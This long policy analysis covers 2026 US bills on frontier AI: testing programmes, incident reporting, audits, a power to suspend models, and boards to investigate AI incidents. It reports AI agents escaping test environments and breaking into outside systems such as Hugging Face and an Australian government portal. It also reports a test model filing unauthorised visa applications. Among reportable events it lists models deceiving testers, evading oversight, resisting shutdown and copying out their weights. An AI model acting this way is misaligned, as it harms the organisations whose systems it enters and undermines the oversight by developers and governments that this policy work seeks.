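If a company refuses to hand over its training data, it may not release its model, even if the model behaved perfectly in the company's own tests. It also owes at least $1 million for each day it refuses. The bill penalises developers for avoiding the programme but sets no penalty for a bad result.

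The bill's text contains no safety criteria and no approval step, although some early coverage described them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, and Reason (2025) described a process of "testing and approval". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* more accurately reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements.

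The bill may not even guarantee testing before release. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says it requires developers to submit systems for testing before deployment. The sponsors probably want this, but the bill doesn't define participation and sets no minimum period between access and release, such as Warner's 21 days. If the Secretary had not yet asked for anything, a developer could argue that signing up was enough.

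A determined Secretary could also use the vague wording to write terms of participation that require developers to follow the containment protocols. The Secretary could then treat a developer that ignored the protocols as out of compliance and therefore banned from deploying. The developer would have a good argument in court, because the bill calls the protocols "recommended". The only rule the bill expressly lets the Secretary propose concerns the computing threshold, and Congress must approve it.

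The power to request material gives the Secretary more leverage. The bill doesn't limit the number of requests, and a developer that hasn't answered one is arguably out of compliance. A Secretary worried about a model could keep asking for more data and delay its release for weeks. However, the requests would have to be "necessary to carry out the program", and a developer could challenge a demand that served only to delay. Repeated requests would also be an awkward way to deal with an emergency, and of little use against a company that had already answered every request and put its model on sale.

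A bill can explicitly include the power to fail a model. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems outright.

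An unfavourable report might still influence a developer. A company that released a model against official advice would find it harder to claim later that it could not have foreseen the harm. But because the tests are classified, the people suing it might never learn that the advice existed.

### The plan for permanent oversight

The bill treats the testing programme as temporary. Under the heading "Plan for Permanent Framework", it would require the Secretary to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI within 360 days of enactment. If the department took the full 90 days to open the programme, it would have 270 days left to test models and write the plan. It would then have to update the plan at least once a year.

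The bill names many of the options that the Secretary must cover, mostly in its list of contents for the plan. It lists nationalisation separately, among the programme's activities, as a possible response if artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control.

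| Option named in the bill | What it could involve | Would it allow a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and certification | Checks of a model against written requirements | Only if a law made certification compulsory |
| Licensing | Official permission to develop or release a model | Yes, if officials could refuse or suspend a licence |
| Continuous monitoring of AI chips, computing resources and cloud services | Early notice of large training runs | No, but officials would know which company to contact |
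| A new office or agency, or more funding | Permanent staff to run the system | Only if Congress gave it that power |
| Measures for "scenarios of imminent concern" | Left to the Secretary | Possibly |
| Nationalisation or "other strategic measures" | Government ownership or control of AI development | Yes, because the government could switch off its own systems |

The Secretary must also propose ways to update the rules as developers get more from the same computing power, so the sponsors seem to have expected their threshold to become outdated.

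The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains the clearest evidence in any of these bills that the sponsors expected stronger powers to follow. It would order the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements, and its statement of purpose presents the tests as a way to give Congress the evidence it needs for federal oversight. Ross's 2026 bill calls only for ideas on voluntary information sharing, and LaHood's playbook bill left the NSA free to conclude that the government need not get involved.

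The evidence is weaker on emergency powers. The bill does not address whether an official should be able to order a running model shut down. Its closest provision calls for options in scenarios of imminent concern, and a Secretary could meet that requirement by proposing faster reporting. Congress would not have to vote on the plan. A Secretary who disliked regulation could also comply by recommending a licence with very few requirements.

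Axios noted that the sponsors had backed a framework for AI guardrails in the previous Congress. That 2023 framework called for an independent body to license developers of advanced models. By 2025 they were asking for tests first and a recommendation on licensing later. The bill may be a first step towards the licensing they wanted, or a fallback after they concluded that licensing could not pass. In either case, a senator who opposed licensing could cite the programme, which runs for seven years, as a reason to wait for more data.

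Naming strong options also carries political risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee, co-sponsored S. 2938 on 19 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. The same month she released a discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. A summary from her office lists an Energy Department evaluation programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938. Of everything published by early December 2026, her draft comes closest to a successor bill, though it runs to nearly 300 pages and also covers children's safety and copyright. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) lists the study of nationalisation among the provisions that the think tank believes would irreparably damage American technological leadership. The study would not nationalise anything, but including it made the draft easier to criticise.

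### Why the Energy Department

The case for the Energy Department rests on its laboratories. An earlier bill to expand the department's AI work, the *Department of Energy AI Act* from Senator Manchin's office, cited its 17 national laboratories, their more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the classified computers the department uses to maintain nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, a tester must know the correct answer, and few people outside the department are allowed to know it. The laboratories also have long experience of keeping valuable secrets, which matters if developers have to hand over their models' weights.

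This expertise covers only part of the programme. Nuclear physicists have no special knowledge of civil liberties or labour markets, and the study of deceptive behaviour in AI is a young field in which many of the experts work at private companies and in small research groups. The bill's provision for outside assessors would help, but it authorises no money to pay them and leaves additional funding to be addressed in the plan.

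The most common objection to federal testing is that it would delay American developers while Chinese developers continue. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At a hearing later that month, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China.

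Supporters can reply that the bill never makes a developer wait for a test result, so a company that has answered the Secretary's requests can release its model immediately. This addresses the fear of an approval queue, but open-ended requests could still delay a release. A deadline for each request, or a fixed waiting period like Warner's, would make the delay predictable.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. The tests are classified, the formal report goes to the developer, and the plan goes to Congress, and the bill doesn't require a public version of any of them. A hospital choosing between two models might never learn that one had failed badly in testing. Yet Blumenthal said the programme would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

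Representative Lori Trahan made a related argument for her own bill, which would put AI safety work in the Commerce Department. She wanted the work "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than inside the national security agencies, Roll Call reported. Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published a letter in August asking the administration to explain, in an unclassified response, the process and standards it uses to decide when a model is too risky to release or keep running.

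The department has good reason to keep some results secret, since a published account of how testers extracted instructions for a weapon would help others do the same. But it could publish the kinds of risk it tests for and whether a developer took part, since neither would reveal the method. The bill could require an unclassified summary, as LaHood's playbook bill did.

Opponents can also argue that the programme would duplicate CAISI's testing. Supporters can reply that CAISI depends on developers' consent and the Energy Department would not. Hawley told Roll Call that he wanted "a little more process around" the administration's informal testing so that it would continue. The two bodies could also divide the work. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, includes an endorsement that praises her draft for both strengthening the Energy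 Department's testing and permanently authorising CAISI. But S. 2938 doesn't mention CAISI, so under that bill a developer might have to give two agencies the same model and answer two sets of questions.

The department would also be assessing the dangers of an industry that the Trump administration wanted it to help grow. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought to speed up permits for AI data centres and expand the energy supply, FedScoop noted. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors, largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Such a conflict would matter less in a programme that only tests and advises. If the Secretary recommended licensing, the conflict would be a strong argument for having the "new agency" mentioned in the bill issue the licences.

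### The push for a vote in September 2026

The latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* is the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The break-ins of summer 2026 gave the sponsors a reason to try again, and in mid-September they wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938 as introduced a year earlier. They argued that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that such agents could cause havoc, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender's report on the letter links to that text of the bill.

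The timing was poor because Johnson had indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on a different AI bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that congressional sources considered it the only one with a chance before 2027. Hawley and Blumenthal were therefore asking for floor time from a leader with a competing bill, and Cruz, who was also working on that bill, chaired the committee that held theirs.

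That bill then stalled too. Cruz said he had no bipartisan agreement on it and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 29 September 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, doubted that even that session would produce a broad AI law (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was one on electricity costs. In late September Cruz also blocked Warner's other testing bill, the one with Brian Schatz.

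On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that attack outside systems, and Blumenthal used it to urge support for the evaluation bill. Hawley focused on a new proposal he had announced the day before. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply when either uses an AI agent to commit crimes. The proposal is not a successor to S. 2938, since it would give companies a financial reason to be careful but would not let officials see a model before it did damage.

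Marius Hobbhahn, a witness who founded Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, wanted more than either bill offers. He recommended compulsory evaluations by embedded testers while a company develops a model and uses it internally. He also wanted companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning so that investigators could reconstruct what the agents did and why. S. 2938 would let the Secretary ask for material on a model in training, but it would not require developers to keep such records or have testers on site.

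The sponsors did not get their vote in September. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute wrote that federal law still did not require a risk evaluation before release. S. 2938 will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first. Hawley's and Blumenthal's terms both run past that date, so they can reintroduce the bill and decide then whether to add a pass mark.

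## Compulsory incident reports and audits for frontier developers

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would learn about a dangerous model mainly by asking the developer for material. Between June and November 2026, House members proposed four measures that would instead require developers to report incidents to the government. Two of the four also include a power to stop a model, so they go beyond planning.

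### A seven-day report to the Commerce Department

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows no action after the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that day. Moran thought a separate reporting bill could win bipartisan support and move faster than a broad one, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

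The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to set thresholds, based on capability or other measures, and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A designated developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had happened:

- A model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its testers, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems.
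- Someone gained access to the model weights or made a credible attempt to steal them, or the model itself seemed to be trying to copy them out.
- A model proved capable of seriously helping with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure.
- A model showed, without prompting, that it could automate or greatly speed up AI research in a way that could have serious implications for security or safety.
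- A model proved capable of helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise get.
- One of these events was likely to happen and would have been serious, but luck or an outsider prevented it.

The Secretary could add events by rule. Several listed items concern what a model can do, so a developer might have to file a report even if nothing had gone wrong. Given the break-ins of 2026, most new frontier models could plausibly meet the cyberattack item.

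The first report would describe the event, when the developer discovered it, and any known cause. The developer would have to send follow-up reports as it learned more and took steps to reduce the risk. Commerce would set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents that posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. In those cases, Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, lists evidence of autonomous self-improvement as a trigger for this notice, but the bill's text requires the notice only when the risk is imminent or ongoing.

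The bill would probably have covered the warning signs at OpenAI in late May 2026. It excludes behaviour that a developer deliberately provokes in a test, but only if the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in normal use, and OpenAI had not set out to test whether its agents would leave their environment. If Commerce had designated the model, a report would have been due in early June, about five weeks before the break-in. But the bill requires a company only to report what it knows, not to look for problems or ensure that staff observations reach someone who understands them.

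### What Commerce could do with a report

Moran's bill offers developers much more protection than the Ross and Warner bills. Commerce could not release reports under public-records laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local agency could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. A victim could still sue over the incident itself, using evidence obtained elsewhere.

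Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which would have to respect the same limits. As an exception, any agency could use the information "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. Agencies may need this exception to warn other companies quickly about a model that resists shutdown, but it does not give them any new power over the model.

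A developer that failed to report would face a fine of up to $2 million a day. The Secretary could also issue orders, subpoena records and require "corrective action", such as handing over missing documents, but only "to enforce this section". Because the section is about reports, "corrective action" would not include changes to a dangerous model, and a developer that reported on time could keep the model running.

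Moran evidently thought someone should have the power to intervene. A month later he joined Ted Lieu in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). His two bills would fit together, since an official deciding whether to halt a model would need the kind of information the first bill collects.

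### The Great American AI Act draft

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA), who had co-sponsored Ross's 2024 bill, and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of a broader proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Much of the draft deals with jobs, research and fraud, but its first part would regulate frontier developers.

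The draft uses the same threshold as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 10^26 training operations, but applies only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. These companies would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to CAISI. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and any failure of "risk-mitigation measures", which could include every successful attempt to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

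Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that certain kinds of model behaviour or misuse will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Twice a year, an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI, would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

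CAISI would get up to $100 million a year. LawAI describes CAISI's new role, outside NIST, as "quasi-regulatory". From January 2028, CAISI would also have to tell Congress each year about any gaps in its legal authority that stopped it from keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, a broader requirement than the similar one in Warner's bill.

The reporting and audit duties would expire three years after enactment. Audits would not have to start until the end of the first year, so a developer might undergo only four or five before Congress had to decide whether to renew the duties.

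### How the FRONTIER Act differs from the draft

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), without waiting for CAISI to identify gaps. The bill turns one part of the draft into formal legislation, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists further sponsors from both parties and shows the bill pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

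Everyone who trains a frontier model, whatever their income, would have to report incidents and publish a risk report with each new model. A company would also have to maintain a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also need a licensed auditor. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to extend the stricter duties to developers of cheaper models, even if those models became dangerous.

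The reporting deadline falls from 15 days to 72 hours, counted from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The definition of an incident still covers theft of weights and loss of control, with no need to show injury. The bill drops the broad item on failed safeguards and adds harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that the signs in late May did not yet amount to it. Companies in the upper two groups would also send Commerce a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

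The yearly audit covers only whether a company has kept to its own framework. The licensed auditor would assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, and would report to Commerce and the company at least every six months. The auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If the auditor recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to explain what it had done or intended to do, and the auditor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill does not require the company to adopt the changes.

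Safeguards are "adequate" here if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people has an expected loss of one life, so an auditor could approve it if its medical uses were likely to save two. Many people would want a stricter test for disasters on that scale, and auditors would also have to decide whose benefits count.

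Auditors would have some reason to be strict, although the companies would pay them. Commerce would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But victims of a disaster could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

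### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary full halt authority, meaning the power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither Moran's reporting bill nor the June draft includes this power. The June draft required auditors to refer such risks to the Attorney General within seven days if they arose from a breach of the audit rules. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to refer them within 72 hours to the Secretary, who could act even if the developer had complied with every rule.

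In an emergency, the Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too close. The order would take effect when the developer received it and lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and rule. If both used all their time, the ruling would come on day 40, leaving at most five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

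A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

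The threshold for an order is unclear. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk of harm that could be years away. A court might well require the harm itself to be near, because otherwise Congress would have had little reason to write "imminent". In the Hugging Face case, the Secretary would have had to show that the agents could foreseeably cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, perhaps by attacking a hospital network or a bank next.

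The bill would also make section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any action taken on that ground outside section 8. A president therefore could not use general emergency powers to stop a model for this reason, and a later law giving the power to another department would have to refer expressly to section 8. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds. For example, the larger developers would need a current registration to develop or operate a frontier model, so the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer that had failed to register.

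The sponsors asked CAISI which powers it lacked, and about seven weeks later they proposed a shutdown power. We would expect this sequence if reporting rules are groundwork for stronger law, although no such law has been enacted so far.

### What would happen to state laws

Both texts would take away some of the states' powers over AI. The main example of state regulation is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish safety frameworks, but the law does not require audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that how California implements the law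 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

The June draft would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people deploy and use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The ban and the federal duties would expire together, so states could presumably enforce their own rules again if Congress did not renew the act.

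The FRONTIER Act's bar is narrower but has no expiry date. It covers only rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports that concern catastrophic risk. It prohibits "new substantive obligations", so one could argue that laws already in force would survive. The sponsors intend otherwise, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

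On the sponsors' reading, there would also be a gap in incident reporting, because the bar would apply from enactment but Commerce would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel. Until it did, developers would have to report an incident only if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could close the gap by delaying the bar until the channel opened.

In return, state attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the reporting and audit rules. The draft also protected AI whistleblowers from retaliation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act omits this protection while inviting members of the public to report incidents. An engineer could report an incident this way, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

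### The SAFE AI Act outline

A third group of House members wants federal requirements that would leave state laws in place. On 19 November 2026, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. It also promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger.

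Johnson reports that developers would also have to disclose how they use AI to carry out research and development autonomously. The sponsors have not yet introduced a bill. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text, and with only weeks left in this Congress, they will almost certainly have to introduce it in the next one. Beyer's record fits the groundwork theory well, since he co-sponsored both of Ross's voluntary bills and now supports compulsory reports and a shutdown power.

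### The reporting clocks compared

| Measure | Ordinary report | Urgent report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, to Commerce | Sooner; Commerce sets the deadline | Bill in committee |
| Great American AI Act | 15 days, to CAISI | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, to Commerce | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Bill in committee |
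| SAFE AI Act | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | Outline |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | In force |

New York's RAISE Act also uses a 72-hour period, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The length of the reporting period would have made little difference in the Hugging Face attack. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, a report would have been due on 23 July under a 72-hour rule and on 4 August under a 15-day rule. The company went public before either date. It matters more whether the period starts when a company sees a warning sign or only when it recognises a disaster, and Moran's bill is the strongest on that point.

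The White House has asked for faster reports than any of these measures would require, though no statute backs the request. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government, and a legal duty would matter most for a company less willing to do so.

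### Too weak for safety groups, too heavy for industry

Safety groups object that reports and audits leave companies in charge of their own standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argued that transparency will not be enough without binding federal standards. It wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits before companies deploy models, including internally.

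The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the coalition's objection. Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and companies would have to follow the frameworks they publish. But the sponsors' summary describes this rule-making power as "narrow", and a company could reject an auditor's advice about any danger short of an imminent catastrophe. The objection therefore still applies to most of the risks an auditor is likely to find.

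The groups also object to the June draft's preemption of state laws. When the draft came out, Brad Carson, ARI's president, said it turned the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but did not think it justified overriding the states. He endorsed Moran's bill, which leaves state safety laws in place.

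Obernolte and Trahan argued for one set of rules in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing, and that a federal law is worthwhile only if it replaces them. This argument is strongest for reporting, where a company might otherwise have to describe one incident on several forms with different deadlines. It is weaker for safety standards, because a developer can usually meet the strictest state's rule everywhere. Preemption also seems to be part of the trade for stronger federal powers. Stan reported that the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws.

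Industry critics have attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would allow penalties of $1 million per violation per day, whereas state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. The FRONTIER Act keeps the daily penalty but partly addresses the complaint about audits by reserving the most demanding ones for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. A small developer that crosses the computing threshold would only have to report incidents and publish risk information.

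Other opponents doubt that new duties are needed. At the House hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy nonprofit, said the break-ins resulted from human decisions about test environments and passwords, and that existing law could hold people responsible for careless decisions. He may be right about the causes, but lawsuits and investigations usually begin after someone notices the damage, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed anything. A reporting duty would also cover near misses, where there is no victim to bring a lawsuit.

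Representative Burlison warned at the same hearing that a rule could take two or three years to write and be out of date by the time it took effect. The record of cyber incident reporting supports him. Four years after Congress ordered infrastructure operators to report serious attacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Moran's bill itself lists most of the reportable events, which should save time, but no developer would have to report anything until Commerce had decided which models to cover.

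## Boards to investigate AI incidents after they happen

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed two boards to review AI incidents. Even under the strictest reporting bill, the first account of an incident would come from the company whose model caused it, and that account can be wrong. Anthropic revised its explanation of its models' break-ins after six weeks, and no outside body was responsible for checking either version.

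### The two proposals

Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026. The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would have a technical staff of engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

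The board would coordinate with the Commerce Secretary and review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also examine near misses, in which someone narrowly averted an unauthorised hack by an agent, systemic weaknesses in the AI supply chain, and gaps in federal oversight.

Markey argues that the public is learning about the attacks "piecemeal" because companies have little incentive to disclose their failures. The day before, for example, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. The breach happened in June and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

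Independent groups already do some of this work. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, but Johnson notes that developers control the scope, terms and timing of the access they give such groups. Markey's board could subpoena witnesses, so it could question an engineer even if the employer objected. It would also need to compel records, because the best evidence of what an agent did is in its logs and written reasoning.

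The board would work separately from regulators and would not assign "legal fault or liability". For example, it could find that a badly configured test machine let an agent reach the internet, but not that the developer had been negligent. This restriction would not by itself stop a victim from suing over the same events.

The second proposal is bipartisan. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, that lawmakers also want safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use and stronger coordination between CISA and technology providers. The safeguards, like the Defense Department's proposed incident programme, would address a risk the government can already control as a customer. Closer coordination with providers would help most when one company's failure affects many agencies at once, because CISA would need that company's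 help to identify the systems at risk.

The November proposal came with less than seven weeks left in this Congress, and Markey's bill is hardly more likely to pass before January. Markey sits on the Senate Commerce Committee (his news release, via Targeted News Service), but its chairman, Ted Cruz, blocked another Democratic AI bill in November.

### Which of the 2026 incidents would qualify

For most incidents, Markey's board would first have to determine who the victim was. If the bill follows the usual definition in federal law, critical infrastructure means systems so vital that losing them would seriously damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government groups such infrastructure into 16 sectors, including information technology, but a company does not qualify as critical infrastructure just by belonging to one.

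| Incident | Link to a federal system or critical infrastructure | Could Markey's board review it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Disputable | Probably, as a supply-chain weakness |
| OpenAI's agents breach the Australian portal | No obvious link | Probably not as a hack |
| Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models enter outside organisations | Depends on each victim | Only some, if any |
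| A Claude model takes unauthorised actions online during a UK government test | Depends on what it reached | Unclear |
| A model in testing at Anthropic files 20 visa applications | A State Department website | Yes, if filing the forms counts as a hack |

The board could investigate the attack on Hugging Face more easily through its power to examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain than as an attack on critical infrastructure. Few people outside the technology industry would notice if Hugging Face went offline for a day, so the company might not count as critical infrastructure. But many developers download models and datasets from it, and an intruder who altered those files could affect all of them. The supply-chain power might also let the board examine Irregular, the testing contractor involved in incidents at four developers.

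The other break-ins show the weakness of a test based on the victim. Suppose two agents escape from the same badly configured machine, one into a power company's network and the other into a clothing retailer's. The board could review the first case but probably not the second, although the cause and the lesson would be the same. Aviation has a simpler rule, under which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, must investigate civil aviation accidents in the United States, whoever owns the aircraft.

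The visa episode has the clearest link to a federal system, though it was among the least harmful. It may not have involved unauthorized access, because anyone can fill in a public form. A board restricted to "hacks" could therefore have trouble investigating agents that do damage through an ordinary website.

The Australian breach was more serious, but the victim was a foreign government. Australian investigators would have to seek logs from an American company, and no international arrangement covers this situation for AI agents. Aviation has one, which lets the country that built an aircraft send a representative to an investigation abroad. The NTSB used it to take part in the inquiries into the Boeing 737 Max crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

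The clause on near misses is less useful for reviewing the warning signs at OpenAI in late May, because nobody narrowly averted a hack. The board could study those signs when reviewing the July attack. To review them in June, it would have had to learn of them and then either interpret "near miss" more broadly or treat the gap in the test environment as a supply-chain weakness.

The November board's scope depends largely on how its sponsors define an incident. DiMolfetta connects the proposal with a series of technology outages. If the board investigated only losses of service, it would miss most of the 2026 break-ins, because an agent can enter a system without taking it offline.

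### The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–2025

The federal government has tried a similar board for ordinary cyberattacks. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its members were officials and industry experts who kept their full-time jobs. It had no subpoena power, so companies could refuse to take part.

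Biden's order required the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, in which Russian hackers broke into federal agencies' networks through a supplier's software. The board never reviewed that attack. Its first report, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, a free software component used around the world, and its second, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a gang of young extortionists.

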